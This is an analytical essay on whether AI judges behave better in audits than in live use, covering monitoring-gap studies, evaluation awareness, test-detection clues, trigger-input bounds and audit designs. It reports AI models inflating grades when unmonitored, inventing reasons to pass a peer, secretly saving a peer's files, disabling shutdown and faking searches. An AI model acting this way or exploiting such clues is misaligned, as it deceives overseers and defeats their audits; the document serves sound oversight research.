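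To study the effect of monitoring, they use two versions of the task. In the monitored version, the prompt tells the model that the company will review its decisions and will fine-tune or replace evaluators that break policy. In the unmonitored version, it explains that limited resources mean the evaluation will run without supervision. One of their measures is

monitoring gap = rate of inflated scores when unmonitored − rate of inflated scores when monitored

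If a model inflated the score in 30% of unmonitored runs and 10% of monitored ones, the gap would be 20 percentage points. A judge that behaved this way would inflate scores less often in audits than in live use if audit items looked monitored to it and live items didn't.

*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026), a report for Fortune, describes models that appeared to grade accurately when they thought people were watching, but inflated scores or secretly saved the other model's files when they thought nobody was. Gemini 3 Pro invented technical reasons for marking wrong answers as right, to lift the other agent above the threshold. The most dramatic rates in this research concern behavior other than grading. For example, Kahn reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism for a trusted partner 99.7% of the time.

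The models did not always hide what they were doing. The researchers gave them a scratch pad that they were told was unmonitored, and Gemini 3 Flash used it to weigh scoring accurately against protecting its partner. Anyone reading the scratch pad would have learned why the score was wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 often refused the task openly and sometimes argued that the other model deserved an appeal. An operator would notice a refusal, so refusals are much less of a problem for auditing than inflated grades.

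### How much the monitoring contrast can tell us

The two versions of the task differ in more than monitoring. Only the monitored version includes a threat to replace the evaluator, and its policy document adds that evaluators will be replaced if they fail to grade accurately. A model might therefore grade better because of the threat or the reminder to be accurate. A monitored version without these additions would isolate the effect of being watched.

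The follow-up's main measure is also whether the model shuts down the other agent when it fails, as instructed, rather than how the model scores it. A model might give an honest failing grade and then decline to switch the agent off. That would be a serious failure of obedience, but an operator who needed only the grade would still have an accurate one. The rate of inflated scores is therefore more relevant to AI judges.

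Both versions are also tests, including the one that tells the model its grading is unsupervised. A model that doubted this claim might behave well in both, and the measured gap would then be too small. On the other hand, ordinary judges rarely have a history with the model they grade or the power to shut it down. The pharmacy's judge sees a draft reply about ibuprofen and has no reason to think that rejecting it will harm anyone. The scenario shows that some models can grade worse when they believe they are unobserved, but it gives them an unusually strong reason to do so.

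In September 2026, an independent team repeated parts of the study on five models. In most scenarios, the results went in the same direction as the original ones, but the rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20 points. The original researchers had also got different results when they reran that model, so its developer may have changed it.

The replication also replaced the other AI agent with a human employee who would be fired after a poor grade. Across the four models tested, misbehaviour rates did not differ significantly whether the colleague was a human or an AI. *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the original researchers had offered two broad explanations: "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents" and something like solidarity among AIs. The new result favours the first. If that explanation is right, leniency may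 be a greater risk when a judge grades people, such as students or job applicants, than when it screens a chatbot's replies.

### The nearest thing to a training curve

The replication also measured misbehaviour in OLMo-3-7B after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), after preference training (DPO) and in the final model. These results are the nearest available evidence on how training affects this kind of behaviour. The total of the rates for four kinds of misbehaviour stayed fairly level at 16.3, 17.5 and 15.1. But the gap between unmonitored and monitored behaviour rose from 0.7 to 5.0, while the rate of copying another model's files fell from 9.1 to 2.8.

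Further training left the overall amount of misbehaviour about the same but made more of it depend on whether the model expected supervision. This pattern would be worrying in a judge because someone who tested only monitored behaviour would probably conclude that the model had improved.

The evidence for that pattern is weak. It comes from one small model, and a rise of about four points could partly be noise. The rise also spans both DPO and the final stage, so reinforcement learning may not have caused it. The model can read in the scenario whether it is under supervision, so the rise can't show that training made it better at detecting supervision. GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, extracted the scores from the transcripts, and the researchers spot-checked only 50.

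### Judges that go easy on their own work

A judge can look better in testing than in use without noticing any difference between the two. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, studied models that check their own actions, as coding agents often do before submitting a change. The researchers asked for a rating in three ways:

1. A user presents the code in a new conversation.
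2. The model writes the code, and a follow-up question asks for a rating.
3. The model writes the code and rates it in the same response.

Tests showed which code changes worked, so the researchers could measure how well the ratings separated working changes from failing ones. They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen working change gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one. When the model rated its own code, AUROC was 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 after a follow-up question and 0.89 in the same response. AUROC fell because the ratings of failing code rose more than those of working code.

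Developers would probably miss this in an ordinary audit, because they usually test such a model on a fixed set of examples written by other models or people. On such examples, AUROC was 0.99 even when the conversation made the code look like the model's own. A developer could therefore measure almost perfect discrimination in testing, then get an AUROC closer to 0.9 when the model checks its own work.

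The paper's text attributes these figures to Claude Sonnet 4, but a caption describes GPT-5 rating its own code and Sonnet 4 rating GPT-5's. If the caption is right, using two different models may explain some of the difference between fixed examples and the model's own work. It would not explain the fall from 0.99 to 0.89 when a model rated its own code in different formats. A wider comparison of several models also found that the bias was strongest when each model rated its own work.

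Some individual ratings changed far more than the averages suggest. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 after leaking them itself. Shifts that large in the other direction were 5 to 10 times rarer. In one test of code security, models reviewed insecure changes that they had written after reading malicious instructions. They were five times as likely to approve a change in the conversation where they had written it as when a user presented the same change in a new one.

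Simply telling a model that it wrote something had little effect. On insecure code, ratings usually stayed within half a point on a ten-point scale whether the prompt attributed the code to the same model, attributed it to another model or named no author. More reasoning didn't consistently help. So a developer who labelled fixed examples as the model's own work would not reproduce the problem.

Khullar and colleagues say the effect resembles collusion, in which a dishonest model deliberately avoids reporting its own misconduct. But they consider it very unlikely that the models they studied were scheming.

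### Labels, authors and character

Authorship labels do affect how AI judges grade some tasks. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) wanted to separate a judge's preference for its own work from a preference for good writing or a familiar style. They had models choose sets of story constraints from a shared list, so the sets contained no prose, although each model's choices still had a recognisable pattern. Ten models then graded the sets.

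Judges no longer favored their own selections when they didn't know who had made them. After the researchers controlled for selection quality and judge strictness, a small bias against their own selections remained. When selections were labeled, judges scored those marked as their own higher and those marked as another model's lower, whether or not the labels were true.

This seems to conflict with the finding that stated authorship hardly changed ratings of insecure code. The tasks may explain the difference. Code is insecure whoever wrote it, but a set of story constraints has no correct score, so a label can influence the judge more. The HarmBench results fit this explanation, since the notices there changed verdicts most on ambiguous answers.

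The labels changed a judge's belief about an item, and with it the score, while the item stayed the same. A belief that an item is a test could work in a similar way. But the experiment supplied the belief in the prompt, and a belief about who wrote something may not affect a judge in the same way as a belief about who is checking its grading.

Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater capability did not reduce the models' preference for their own work and sometimes increased it. If the study used ordinary generated text, as most research on self-preference has, some of the apparent bias could come from differences in style or quality.

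Training unrelated to grading can also change a judge's scores. Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, compared models trained to have different characters and found that they scored identical stories differently. They only slightly favoured stories by models with their own character or from their own family. An audit score is therefore weak evidence about a later version of the same judge, even if the training in between did not involve judging.

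### One rule in the audit, hundreds in use

The number of rules in the prompt also changes how judges grade. *Aligning Judge Models to be Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' verdicts on whether a response broke a particular rule when they saw that rule alone and when they saw it within a longer set. In one example, a chatbot tells a parent that melatonin is generally safe for a 10-year-old, suggests trying it for a few weeks and doesn't recommend seeing a doctor. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke a rule against giving regulated advice when it saw only that rule. When it saw the whole of OpenAI's Model Spec, which contains the same rule, it found no violation.

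The inconsistency was almost always toward leniency, and it grew with the number of rules in every model tested. Prompts that asked for more structured reasoning did not reliably help, but further training and clearer rules did. Liao and colleagues think one cause may be that developers usually train models to follow such documents by rewarding them for one rule at a time.

An operator could easily build this gap into an audit. Suppose the pharmacist tests the judge on the paracetamol reply with only the dose rule in the prompt, because that makes the correct verdict easy to establish. In use, the judge works from the company's full policy of 60 rules. It may reject the reply in the audit and approve an equally dangerous one for a customer, without suspecting that the first was a test.

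*The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) points out that reports on AI judges often omit what the judge saw. Without the full prompt, a reader can't tell whether an audit used the same rules, conversation format and author labels as the judge's real work. Clinical trials, by contrast, specify in advance what the people assessing patients may know about them.

### The experiment nobody seems to have run

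To find out whether reinforcement learning makes a judge's audit record more misleading, researchers would need to run an early and a late checkpoint as judges on two sets of items. One set would look like tests to the judge and the other would look like real work. They could then calculate

change in gap = (late accuracy on test-like items − late accuracy on real-looking items) − (early accuracy on test-like items − early accuracy on real-looking items)

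Suppose the early checkpoint gets 90% of the test-like items right and 88% of the others, and the late checkpoint gets 95% and 89%. The gap has grown by four points, from two to six. The judge has improved on both sets, but its test score now overstates its accuracy on other work by more.

Subtracting the early gap removes differences between the sets that affect both checkpoints equally, such as one set being easier. But if training mainly improved the judge's mathematics and the test-like set contained more mathematics, the gap would grow even if looking like a test had no effect on the judge's grading. Using two versions of each item that differ only in how much they look like tests would largely avoid this problem.

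The researchers would also have to sort the items once and keep the same groups at every checkpoint. A late checkpoint may recognise more items as tests, leaving only the most realistic ones in the unrecognised group. If those are also the hardest, accuracy on that group would fall even if the judge graded every item as well as before.

Outsiders could run this experiment on OLMo 3's public checkpoints. But if they found no growing gap, the result might not apply to a model like o3, because o3 became more reward-seeking during training and OLMo 3 apparently did not.

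## How much does a clean audit record prove?

A clean audit record is good evidence about a judge that recognises half of its audit items, provided it recognises each one separately. If the judge recognises nearly all of them, the record is almost no evidence of how it grades when it expects no check. Current models can often tell tests from real use when researchers ask them to, but the published measurements cover chats and coding sessions, and nobody appears to have repeated them with grading items.

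### Can models tell tests from real use?

Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of evaluation awareness in 2025, using 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and nine leading models. According to Li and colleagues, who extended that work, the best AUROC scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps. Guessing would score 0.5.

In the newer comparison by Li and colleagues, the latest model from each of three developers did best. Google's score rose from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.87 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and OpenAI's rose from 0.78 to 0.83. In 2025, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues found that the internal signal separating tests from real use strengthens with model size, across 15 open models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They left out the Qwen models, which did not follow the pattern, so the trend may be less general than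 it looks.

How often a model calls a transcript a test depends heavily on how the question is worded. Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 about transcripts from two benchmarks of realistic work. It called at most 5% of them tests when asked about the motivation behind them, but more than 89% when asked about their origin.

Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, separated two things that can make a model suspect a test, the task and the environment around it. They took tasks from their own staff's use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and re-ran them in a simulation that copied its tools and instructions. Models saw a simulated session beside a real one and had to pick out the test. Most did worse than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time. But even in this realistic simulation, when the task gave the model a chance to sabotage safety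 research, every model judged the session more test-like than real use, often because the stakes were so high.

Standard automated audits are much easier to spot. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, four models compared such audits with real conversations and judged the audit more realistic in only 1% to 14% of pairings. After the researchers refined the audits, the range rose to 6% to 26%. Subject matter may partly explain why the audits seemed less realistic, because the real conversations were ordinary user chats and the audits were built to provoke misbehaviour.

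Chaudhary and colleagues examined the models' internal activity. The other researchers asked the models directly, so their results are better evidence of what a judge could notice than of what it does notice at work.

### What might give an audit item away

Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, sorted the reasons six small open models gave for calling a prompt a test into rigid formatting, artificial details such as mock websites, memory of a known benchmark, and inferences about the prompt's purpose. Formatting and artificial details made up over 90% of the reasons in models under 5 billion parameters but about 60% in models of around 12 billion, where memory and inference made up about 35%. Tidying the format would therefore probably hide a test less well from a large judge than from a small one, although the stated reasons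 may not be the real ones.

An audit of a judge can also contain clues that it is a test. In the running example, the pharmacist writes a careful reply and then doubles the paracetamol dose. A chatbot that gets a dose wrong may well be vague or incomplete elsewhere too, so a single glaring error in otherwise flawless text could look planted. A clear-cut item is another clue, because operators have reason to pick clear cases for an audit, while many live replies are debatable. To detect tests, Li and colleagues asked, among other questions, whether the requester seems to know already what a good response would look like, which is true of an audit almost by definition.

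Honeypots are probably easier to recognise than plain items, because staged temptation may be the most conspicuous clue that an item is a test. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, a 2025 study, trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model. The classifiers labelled existing deception tests as test-like.

A judge may also recognize a template. If the pharmacist makes 50 items by changing the drug and the dose in one reply, a judge that sees them one at a time can't compare them, but it may have seen the template in training, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 had seen material like its honeypots. Which model wrote the replies can matter too. Li and colleagues found that sessions produced by Claude Opus 4.5 looked most like real use to every model they tested. An audit built from one model's replies could therefore stand out from live work made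 up of another model's replies, even if nothing else looked staged.

None of these clues has to be conclusive. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model's behaviour can depend on any systematic difference between test inputs and real ones. This dependence may be strategic or a simple failure to generalise, and test results alone aren't enough to distinguish the two.

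A clue can also mislead the judge harmlessly. If the judge takes every dangerous dose for a test, it will grade a real overdose as carefully as a planted one, and the audit will still predict its live work. Souly and colleagues make a similar point about suspicion caused by the task itself, which will also arise in real use if the same tasks occur there.

### Does the need for safety give tests away?

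Some AI safety researchers argue that a sufficiently capable model will always have a way to tell tests from deployment. A test has to be safe, so testers limit what the model can do, for instance by giving it a sealed-off computer. A useful deployment gives the model real influence, and with it the ability to do harm. A model inclined to misbehave could look for signs that its actions had real effects, and behave well until it found one that no tester could have staged. It could do this without classifying every situation correctly. This ability is hard to measure because any "deployment" that researchers stage must also be safe, which makes it another test.

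The argument is much weaker for a judge that only reads text and returns a verdict. Approving the paracetamol reply is dangerous in live work, where a customer may follow the advice, but harmless in an audit, where the pharmacist throws the verdict away. That difference arises after the judge has answered, so the text it reads can be identical in both cases. An agent with access to files, however, can investigate whether the files are real.

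The argument regains some force if the judge has tools. A judge that can search the web or query a customer database could look up the order number in a planted reply and find that no such order exists. Dates can also show whether an item is planted or live. If every audit item dates from before the judge's release, a reply that mentions a later drug recall is almost certainly live.

A more exotic possibility is that the chatbot puts a code phrase in its replies that the judge has learned to approve. Items written by the pharmacist would never contain it. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) proves an extreme version of this: under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone with a secret key can construct inputs that trigger unsafe behaviour, while a tester without the key, and without access to the function that checks for it, has almost no chance of finding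 one. There is no sign that any judge works this way, and copying real replies into the audit would also copy the phrase.

### The largest gap a judge could have

One number limits how far a judge's accuracy can differ between audit items and live ones. The limit applies if the "item" includes everything the judge sees, such as its instructions and rubric, and if the correct verdict depends only on the item. The number is the total variation distance, or TV, between the two collections:

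TV = ½ × the sum, over all possible items, of |share of the audit − share of live work|

TV is 0 when the two collections have the same mix of items, and 1 when no item could occur in both.

Suppose the pharmacy's judge receives only two kinds of reply and can't distinguish between replies of the same kind. Replies with an obvious dosing error make up 40% of the audit and 10% of live work, and the rest are routine. The shares differ by 0.3 for each kind, so TV is ½ × (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3. The audit would most overstate live accuracy for a judge that is always right about the obvious errors and always wrong about the routine replies. That judge would score 40% in the audit and 10% in live work, a gap of 30 points.

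No judge can have a larger gap, because its accuracy on a given item is the same wherever the item appears, and only the mix changes. In general,

audit-live gap ≤ TV × (highest accuracy on any item − lowest accuracy on any item)

The part in brackets can't exceed 1, so the gap can't exceed TV. A more ordinary judge might get 98% of the obvious errors and 88% of the routine replies right. Its gap would be 0.3 × (98 − 88), or 3 points.

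This limit applies whatever causes the gap, including live items being harder, but it doesn't limit the harm that errors do. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* observes that a judge can agree closely with a benchmark and still lead to poor decisions, because errors may do more harm in real use. If one live reply in 1,000 carried an unmistakable sign of being live and the audit otherwise matched, TV would be only 0.001, but a judge handling 10,000 replies a day could still deliberately misjudge about ten of them.

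No one can list every possible item, so operators have to estimate TV with a classifier. They show it equal numbers of audit and live items and ask which is which. Srivastava derives how well the best possible classifier does:

accuracy of the best classifier = (1 + TV) / 2

In the pharmacy example, the best classifier labels obvious errors as audit items and routine replies as live ones. It correctly labels 40% of the audit items and 90% of the live ones, an average of 65%, which matches (1 + 0.3) / 2. If the best possible classifier is right 55% of the time, TV is 0.10 and the gap is at most 10 points. At 75%, the gap could be as large as 50 points.

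The calculation has to group items the way the judge receives them. If the judge grades ten items in one conversation, weak clues in each can add up. Another of Srivastava's results shows that when the total variation distance (TV) between single items is 0.1, the TV between batches of ten can be as high as 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65.

### Why a weak classifier proves little

The formula gives a cap only for the best possible classifier. An ordinary classifier may miss clues that the judge uses, so if it is right 55% of the time, TV is at least 0.10 and could be far higher. For example, an operator who had asked GPT-5.4 only about motivation, and not about origin, would have concluded that those benchmarks passed for real work. Li and colleagues found that using the same fixed set of questions for every model understated some models' AUROC by up to 0.08.

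Small samples add more uncertainty. With 400 items, a measured accuracy of 55% has a margin of error of about five points. Even if the classifier were the best possible, the upper limit on the gap could be anything from 0 to 20 points.

The existing measurements can therefore show only that TV is at least a certain size. If A is an AUROC value, or the share of pairs in which a model correctly picks out the test, then

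TV ≥ 1 − √(2 × (1 − A))

Applied to the results above, this gives:

| Transcripts and model | A | TV is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, lowest-scoring models | 0.76 | 0.31 |
| Li and colleagues, highest-scoring model | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Standard audits against real chats, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.47 |
| Standard audits against real chats, GPT-5.5 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Souly and colleagues, ordinary coding tasks, best model | 0.62 | 0.13 |

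If a judge's audit items differed from its live ones as much as the transcripts in the second row did, the formula would allow a gap of 53 points. The actual gap would probably be much smaller, since a judge rarely goes from always right to always wrong. The last row suggests that careful copying can greatly reduce TV, but the true TV could be higher than the figure shown, because a better classifier might have found differences that these models missed.

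### Srivastava's lower bound

The TV limit bounds how large a gap could be. Srivastava instead asks how wrong an estimate of live performance must be if the tester sees only test results.

The proof compares a safe model with an unsafe one that behaves identically except on certain "trigger" inputs. Triggers make up at most a share ε of test inputs and at least a share δ of real ones. L is the difference in average loss between trigger inputs and others, where loss is a measure of harm or error between 0 and 1. The tester draws m test inputs at random and sees only the outputs. If m × ε is at most 1/6, then for at least one of the two models, any estimate of its real-world risk will be off on average by at least

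(5/24) × δ × L

For a judge, the triggers could be items that it classifies as live. Suppose the pharmacist uses 50 audit items and the judge classifies 0.3% of them as live on average, so m × ε is 0.15. It classifies 90% of live items correctly, and it errs on 20% of the items it classifies as live and 2% of the rest. Then δ is 0.9, L is 0.18, and the bound is (5/24) × 0.9 × 0.18, or about 3.4 percentage points. This judge's live error rate would be 18.2%, compared with 2% for an honest judge, yet their audit results would look almost the same.

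The bound is conservative. If the results were exactly the same, an operator's best guess would be the midpoint of the two rates, which would be wrong by 8.1 points either way.

Srivastava also assumes that the two models' outputs are completely different on trigger inputs, which isn't true of a judge that errs on only a fifth of them. The proof doesn't need that assumption, because smaller differences make the models harder to tell apart. The other assumptions matter more. The unsafe model is a worst case built for the proof, and Srivastava states that the result doesn't imply that ordinary trained models behave this way. The condition on m and ε is also very strict. With 50 items, the judge can mistake at most one audit item in 300 for a live one.

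If the judge mistook 10% of the audit cases for live ones, the more general form of the bound, (δL/4) × (1 − ε)ᵐ, would fall to about 0.02 percentage points. The proof would then no longer rule out a good estimate from the audit, but it wouldn't show that the audit gives one.

### What 50 clean audit items show

A Bayesian calculation, which updates a starting probability using new evidence, can cover the cases where the judge recognises some audit items but not others. Suppose the pharmacist thinks there is a 10% chance that the judge is lenient when it believes nobody is checking. An honest judge errs on 2% of audit items. A lenient judge errs on 2% of the audit items it recognises and 20% of the ones it doesn't. The judge then grades 50 audit items without a mistake.

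An honest judge would do this with probability 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. If a lenient judge recognises each item with probability r, independently of the others, its chance is

(0.98 × r + 0.80 × (1 − r))⁵⁰

At r = 0.9, this is 0.962⁵⁰, or about 14%. The updated probability that the judge is lenient is then

(0.10 × 0.14) / (0.10 × 0.14 + 0.90 × 0.36) ≈ 4%

The middle column of the table repeats the calculation for other values of r. The last column covers a judge that recognises either the whole audit, with probability r, or none of it.

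| r | Chance the judge is lenient, if it spots items one by one | Chance the judge is lenient, if it spots all or none |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0004% | 0.0004% |
| 50% | 0.09% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 4.2% | 9.1% |
| 99% | 9.2% | 9.9% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |

When the judge recognises test items one by one, partial recognition weakens the evidence from a clean record, and only near-perfect recognition destroys it. A judge that recognises half the items still faces about 25 that it doesn't know are tests, and a lenient judge would almost certainly be lenient on some of them. The survey *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* argues that unmitigated awareness compromises the conclusions people draw from tests. Awareness does weaken the evidence here, but how much depends heavily on the share of items the judge recognises.

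The last column shows how much a shared template weakens the audit. If the judge has a 50% chance of recognising the template, the pharmacist is left with a 5.3% probability of leniency, about 60 times as high as when the judge spots half the items independently. Fifty items made from one template may provide little more evidence than a single item.

A larger audit helps if the judge recognizes each audit item independently of the others and misses some. Suppose it grades 500 items and makes 10 mistakes, as many as we would expect from an honest judge. If it recognizes 90% of audit items, the probability that it is lenient falls to about 0.8%. If it recognizes 99%, the probability stays near 9.7%, so the extra 450 items barely change it.

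At 90% recognition, the probability that the judge is lenient is 4.2% after a perfect record on 50 items, but 7.8% after a single error. One error makes this much difference because a lenient judge is nearly twice as likely as an honest one to err on any given item.

The rate at which a judge mentions tests in its reasoning can't stand in for r, since the judge may recognise items without saying so. Still, Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model so often said it was being tested. Whether that was too cautious depends on how many of the tests the model failed to recognise, which the evaluator could not tell from its remarks alone.

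Even when the pharmacist can't tell from a clean audit record whether the judge is lenient, TV limits how much higher its error rate can be in live work. A judge can recognise every audit item by treating almost everything as an audit, but then it will seldom be lenient on live items. The share of items it takes for audits can be at most TV higher among audit items than among live ones. If TV is 0.3 and the judge recognises every audit item, it must also take at least 70% of live items for audits and grade them carefully. With the error rates above, its live error rate could then be at most 7.4%, which is 5.4 points higher than the 2% in the audit.

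## Which tests still work on a judge that may recognise them?

The most dependable test is to re-grade a random sample of a judge's live verdicts. Even a judge that is good at spotting tests can't tell which verdicts will be checked, because the sample is chosen after it has graded them. However, a random sample can easily miss rare failures. Audits built from real traffic can be nearly as realistic, and they can run before a judge is deployed. Paired prompts, checkpoint comparisons and tools that read internal activity can help explain a gap between a judge's behaviour in tests and in use, but none of them can rule one out.

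### Re-grading live verdicts afterwards

Suppose the pharmacy's judge grades the day's replies as usual. That night, a random number generator picks 400 of them, and a pharmacist grades each one without seeing the judge's verdict. If the judge was right on 91%, the margin of error is about 2.8 points. The judge may have learned that its work is checked, but it can't tell which replies will be picked. If it grades more carefully as a result, it will do so on every reply.

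The main drawback is the expert time required. At three minutes a reply, reviewing 400 replies takes 20 hours. Any dangerous reply in the sample has also already reached a customer.

A random sample can easily miss rare failures. If the judge handles 10,000 replies a day and wrongly approves 20 dangerous ones, a random sample of 500 will contain one of them on average, and has a 36% chance of containing none. The pharmacist can find more by sampling risky replies more heavily. If a keyword search picks out 500 replies about high-risk drugs, and these include 18 of the 20 errors, re-grading 400 of them and 100 of the other 9,500 replies should find about 14 errors. To estimate the total, the pharmacist counts each error in the high-risk group as 1.25 errors (500/400) and each error elsewhere as 95 (9,500/100). A single error found outside the high-risk group would therefore make up most of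 the estimate, so this method finds the kinds of errors someone anticipated but can't reliably count the others.

*LLM Judges Have Dark Current* notes that several ratings of the same pair can be defensible, so disagreement with a judge doesn't always mean that the judge is wrong. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) compared judges with human graders on several datasets. People agreed closely with each other on one set of answer pairs (a kappa of 0.92), but on a set of technical-support answers, human agreement was only 0.56, and the best judge scored 0.62. A pharmacist's disagreement with the judge on items like these would have been weak evidence that the judge was wrong. Two experts could grade every item and set aside the ones they disagree on, but a judge may be easiest to sway on those items, as Gupta and colleagues found with ambiguous HarmBench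 answers.

Experts also make mistakes. If the pharmacist and the judge each err on 2% of replies, independently, they will disagree on about 3.9%, which makes the judge look nearly twice as bad as it is. A simple remedy is to mix audit items into the pile and have the same pharmacist grade them too, without the answer key. If h is the pharmacist's error rate on both kinds of item, then for yes-or-no verdicts

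measured gap = true gap × (1 − 2h)

At an error rate of 2%, the measured gap is 96% of the true one.

A second AI judge would re-grade much more cheaply, but it may make the same mistakes. Yang and colleagues had models vote several times on each item and found that the votes tended to be wrong together. For the smallest model, taking the majority of five votes instead of a single vote raised accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Panels of different models also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent. Checks that don't depend on another model's opinion, such as running the code or looking up the maximum dose, are safer.

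### Replaying real traffic

Re-grading requires a judge that is already in use. Before a judge is in use, an operator can test it by replaying past traffic. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe how OpenAI does this with chat models in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply.

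To check how realistic the simulated conversations were, separate copies of GPT-5.2 judged whether each conversation came from a test or from real use. They labelled 98.9% to 100% of ordinary evaluations as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. Metagaming appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.08% of simulated ones. In ordinary evaluations, the rate ranged from 0.8% to 76%, depending on the evaluation.

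The method suits a text-only judge especially well because the operator can copy the whole prompt, including the rubric, and has no tool results to fake. The total variation distance between audit and live items should therefore be small, unless the traffic has since changed.

A replayed item still lacks an answer key, so experts have to grade it. Inserting a known error into a real reply would avoid that work, but one glaring mistake in otherwise flawless text could again reveal the test to the judge. Errors that re-grading has already found are a better source of test items.

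An audit made only of known errors would be unrepresentative, though. OpenAI already had a set of "Challenging Prompts", drawn from real traffic that had led earlier models to misbehave. Williams and colleagues tested how well this set predicted whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less frequent from one model to another. Among the 13 cases where the frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the Challenging Prompts predicted the direction correctly in 7, and replaying a uniform sample of traffic did so in 12. Both sets were real prompts, so realism alone did not make the first one predictive.

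Replay also has limits as a forecast. Predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but for GPT-5.4 the method was no better overall than assuming that rates would not change. Its worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Most of that error seems to have come from differences between the simulation and OpenAI's production systems.

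An AI grader counted the misbehaviour both before and after release, so the forecast would look accurate even if the grader missed the same failures both times. An operator who compares a judge's replayed verdicts only with that judge's live verdicts would have the same problem, which is another reason to pay for human grades.

Judges with tools are harder to test this way. For coding agents, Williams and colleagues used a second model to invent the tool results. Another model, asked to pick the real session from a pair, chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. That rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, after they gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code from the right date, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services. The pharmacy would need a copy of its customer database from the day of each reply, so that looking up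 an order number returns a record.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, a December 2026 post, warns that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. An operator should therefore recheck the realism of the audit items whenever the judge changes.

### Rewriting artificial items

If real traffic is unavailable, an operator can try to make artificial items look more natural. Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues did this with 371 role-playing prompts in *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (2025). They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write seven casual versions of each prompt, then used a probe that reads a Llama model's internal activity to choose the version that looked most like real use.

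The rewriting helped only a little. The share of prompts that the probe classed as realistic rose from 14.8% to 26.4%, so nearly three quarters still looked like tests. Even this gain may be overstated, because the same probe both chose the final versions and scored them. A judge could recognise a test from clues that the probe doesn't detect.

Across six models, rewriting prompts to look less like tests reduced deception by 25 percentage points and increased honesty by 13 points. The workshop version of *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* reports changes about half as large. Both results are the opposite of the usual worry, which is that models behave better when a prompt looks like a test.

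However, the rewriting may have changed more than the prompts' style. One original prompt casts the model as an employee who spreads rumours about a colleague, and asks it to answer a question in character. In the rewritten version, a user who wants the colleague's promotion asks how to undermine her. A model might answer the two differently without suspecting a test, because the rewrite asks it to help a real liar rather than play one. Xiong and colleagues checked all the rewrites by hand and judged that they kept the original intent, but this example suggests that their standard was loose.

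Judging items are easier to rewrite safely because the correct verdict depends mainly on the reply. The pharmacist can remove item numbers and stiff formatting from the prompt without changing the reply. A colleague can then grade the new version to confirm that the correct verdict hasn't changed.

### How to tell whether items look real

Researchers often measure a test's realism by its win rate, which is how often a model shown one test transcript and one real transcript picks the test as more realistic. In 2026, Menon, working with Aranguri of Goodfire, found that the win rate depends on the order of the transcripts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked the test 30 to 43 percentage points more often when the test came second. For Claude Opus 4.5, the difference was 7 to 9 points.

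Showing each pair in both orders removes this bias, but the results still differ from those of rating transcripts individually. When the models rated transcripts one at a time, every real transcript scored higher than every test, which implies a win rate of 0% for the tests. In pairs shown in both orders, the tests won 28% to 45% of comparisons with Sonnet and 4% to 7% with Opus. The experiment used only ten test transcripts and ten real ones, so the exact figures are uncertain.

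A judge usually sees one item at a time, so individual ratings are probably a better guide than pairwise comparisons to what it could notice. Pairwise results may make audits look more realistic than they are, including the copied coding sessions that Souly and colleagues tested.

### The same item with and without signs of a test

To find out whether signs of a test change a verdict, an operator can keep the item the same and vary only those signs. The pharmacist might submit the paracetamol reply once in the usual format and once under the heading "Benchmark item 14 of 50". Over many items,

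cue effect = accuracy with the cue − accuracy without it

Both versions contain the same reply, so differences in difficulty cancel out. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* uses a similar design, with blind and informed conditions as in clinical trials.

*Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) lists cues that can change a model's behaviour, including rubric-like wording, instructions to be careful and notices that someone will review its reasoning. Such cues can make answers longer or more cautious without making them better. The pharmacist should therefore score the verdict separately from the style.

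A neutral heading of the same length and a second run of the unchanged prompt are essential controls, and Gupta and colleagues had neither. The answers must also stay in the same order, or appear in both orders in each condition. One of the stronger judges that Yang and colleagues tested changed 14.7% of its verdicts when only the order of the two answers changed.

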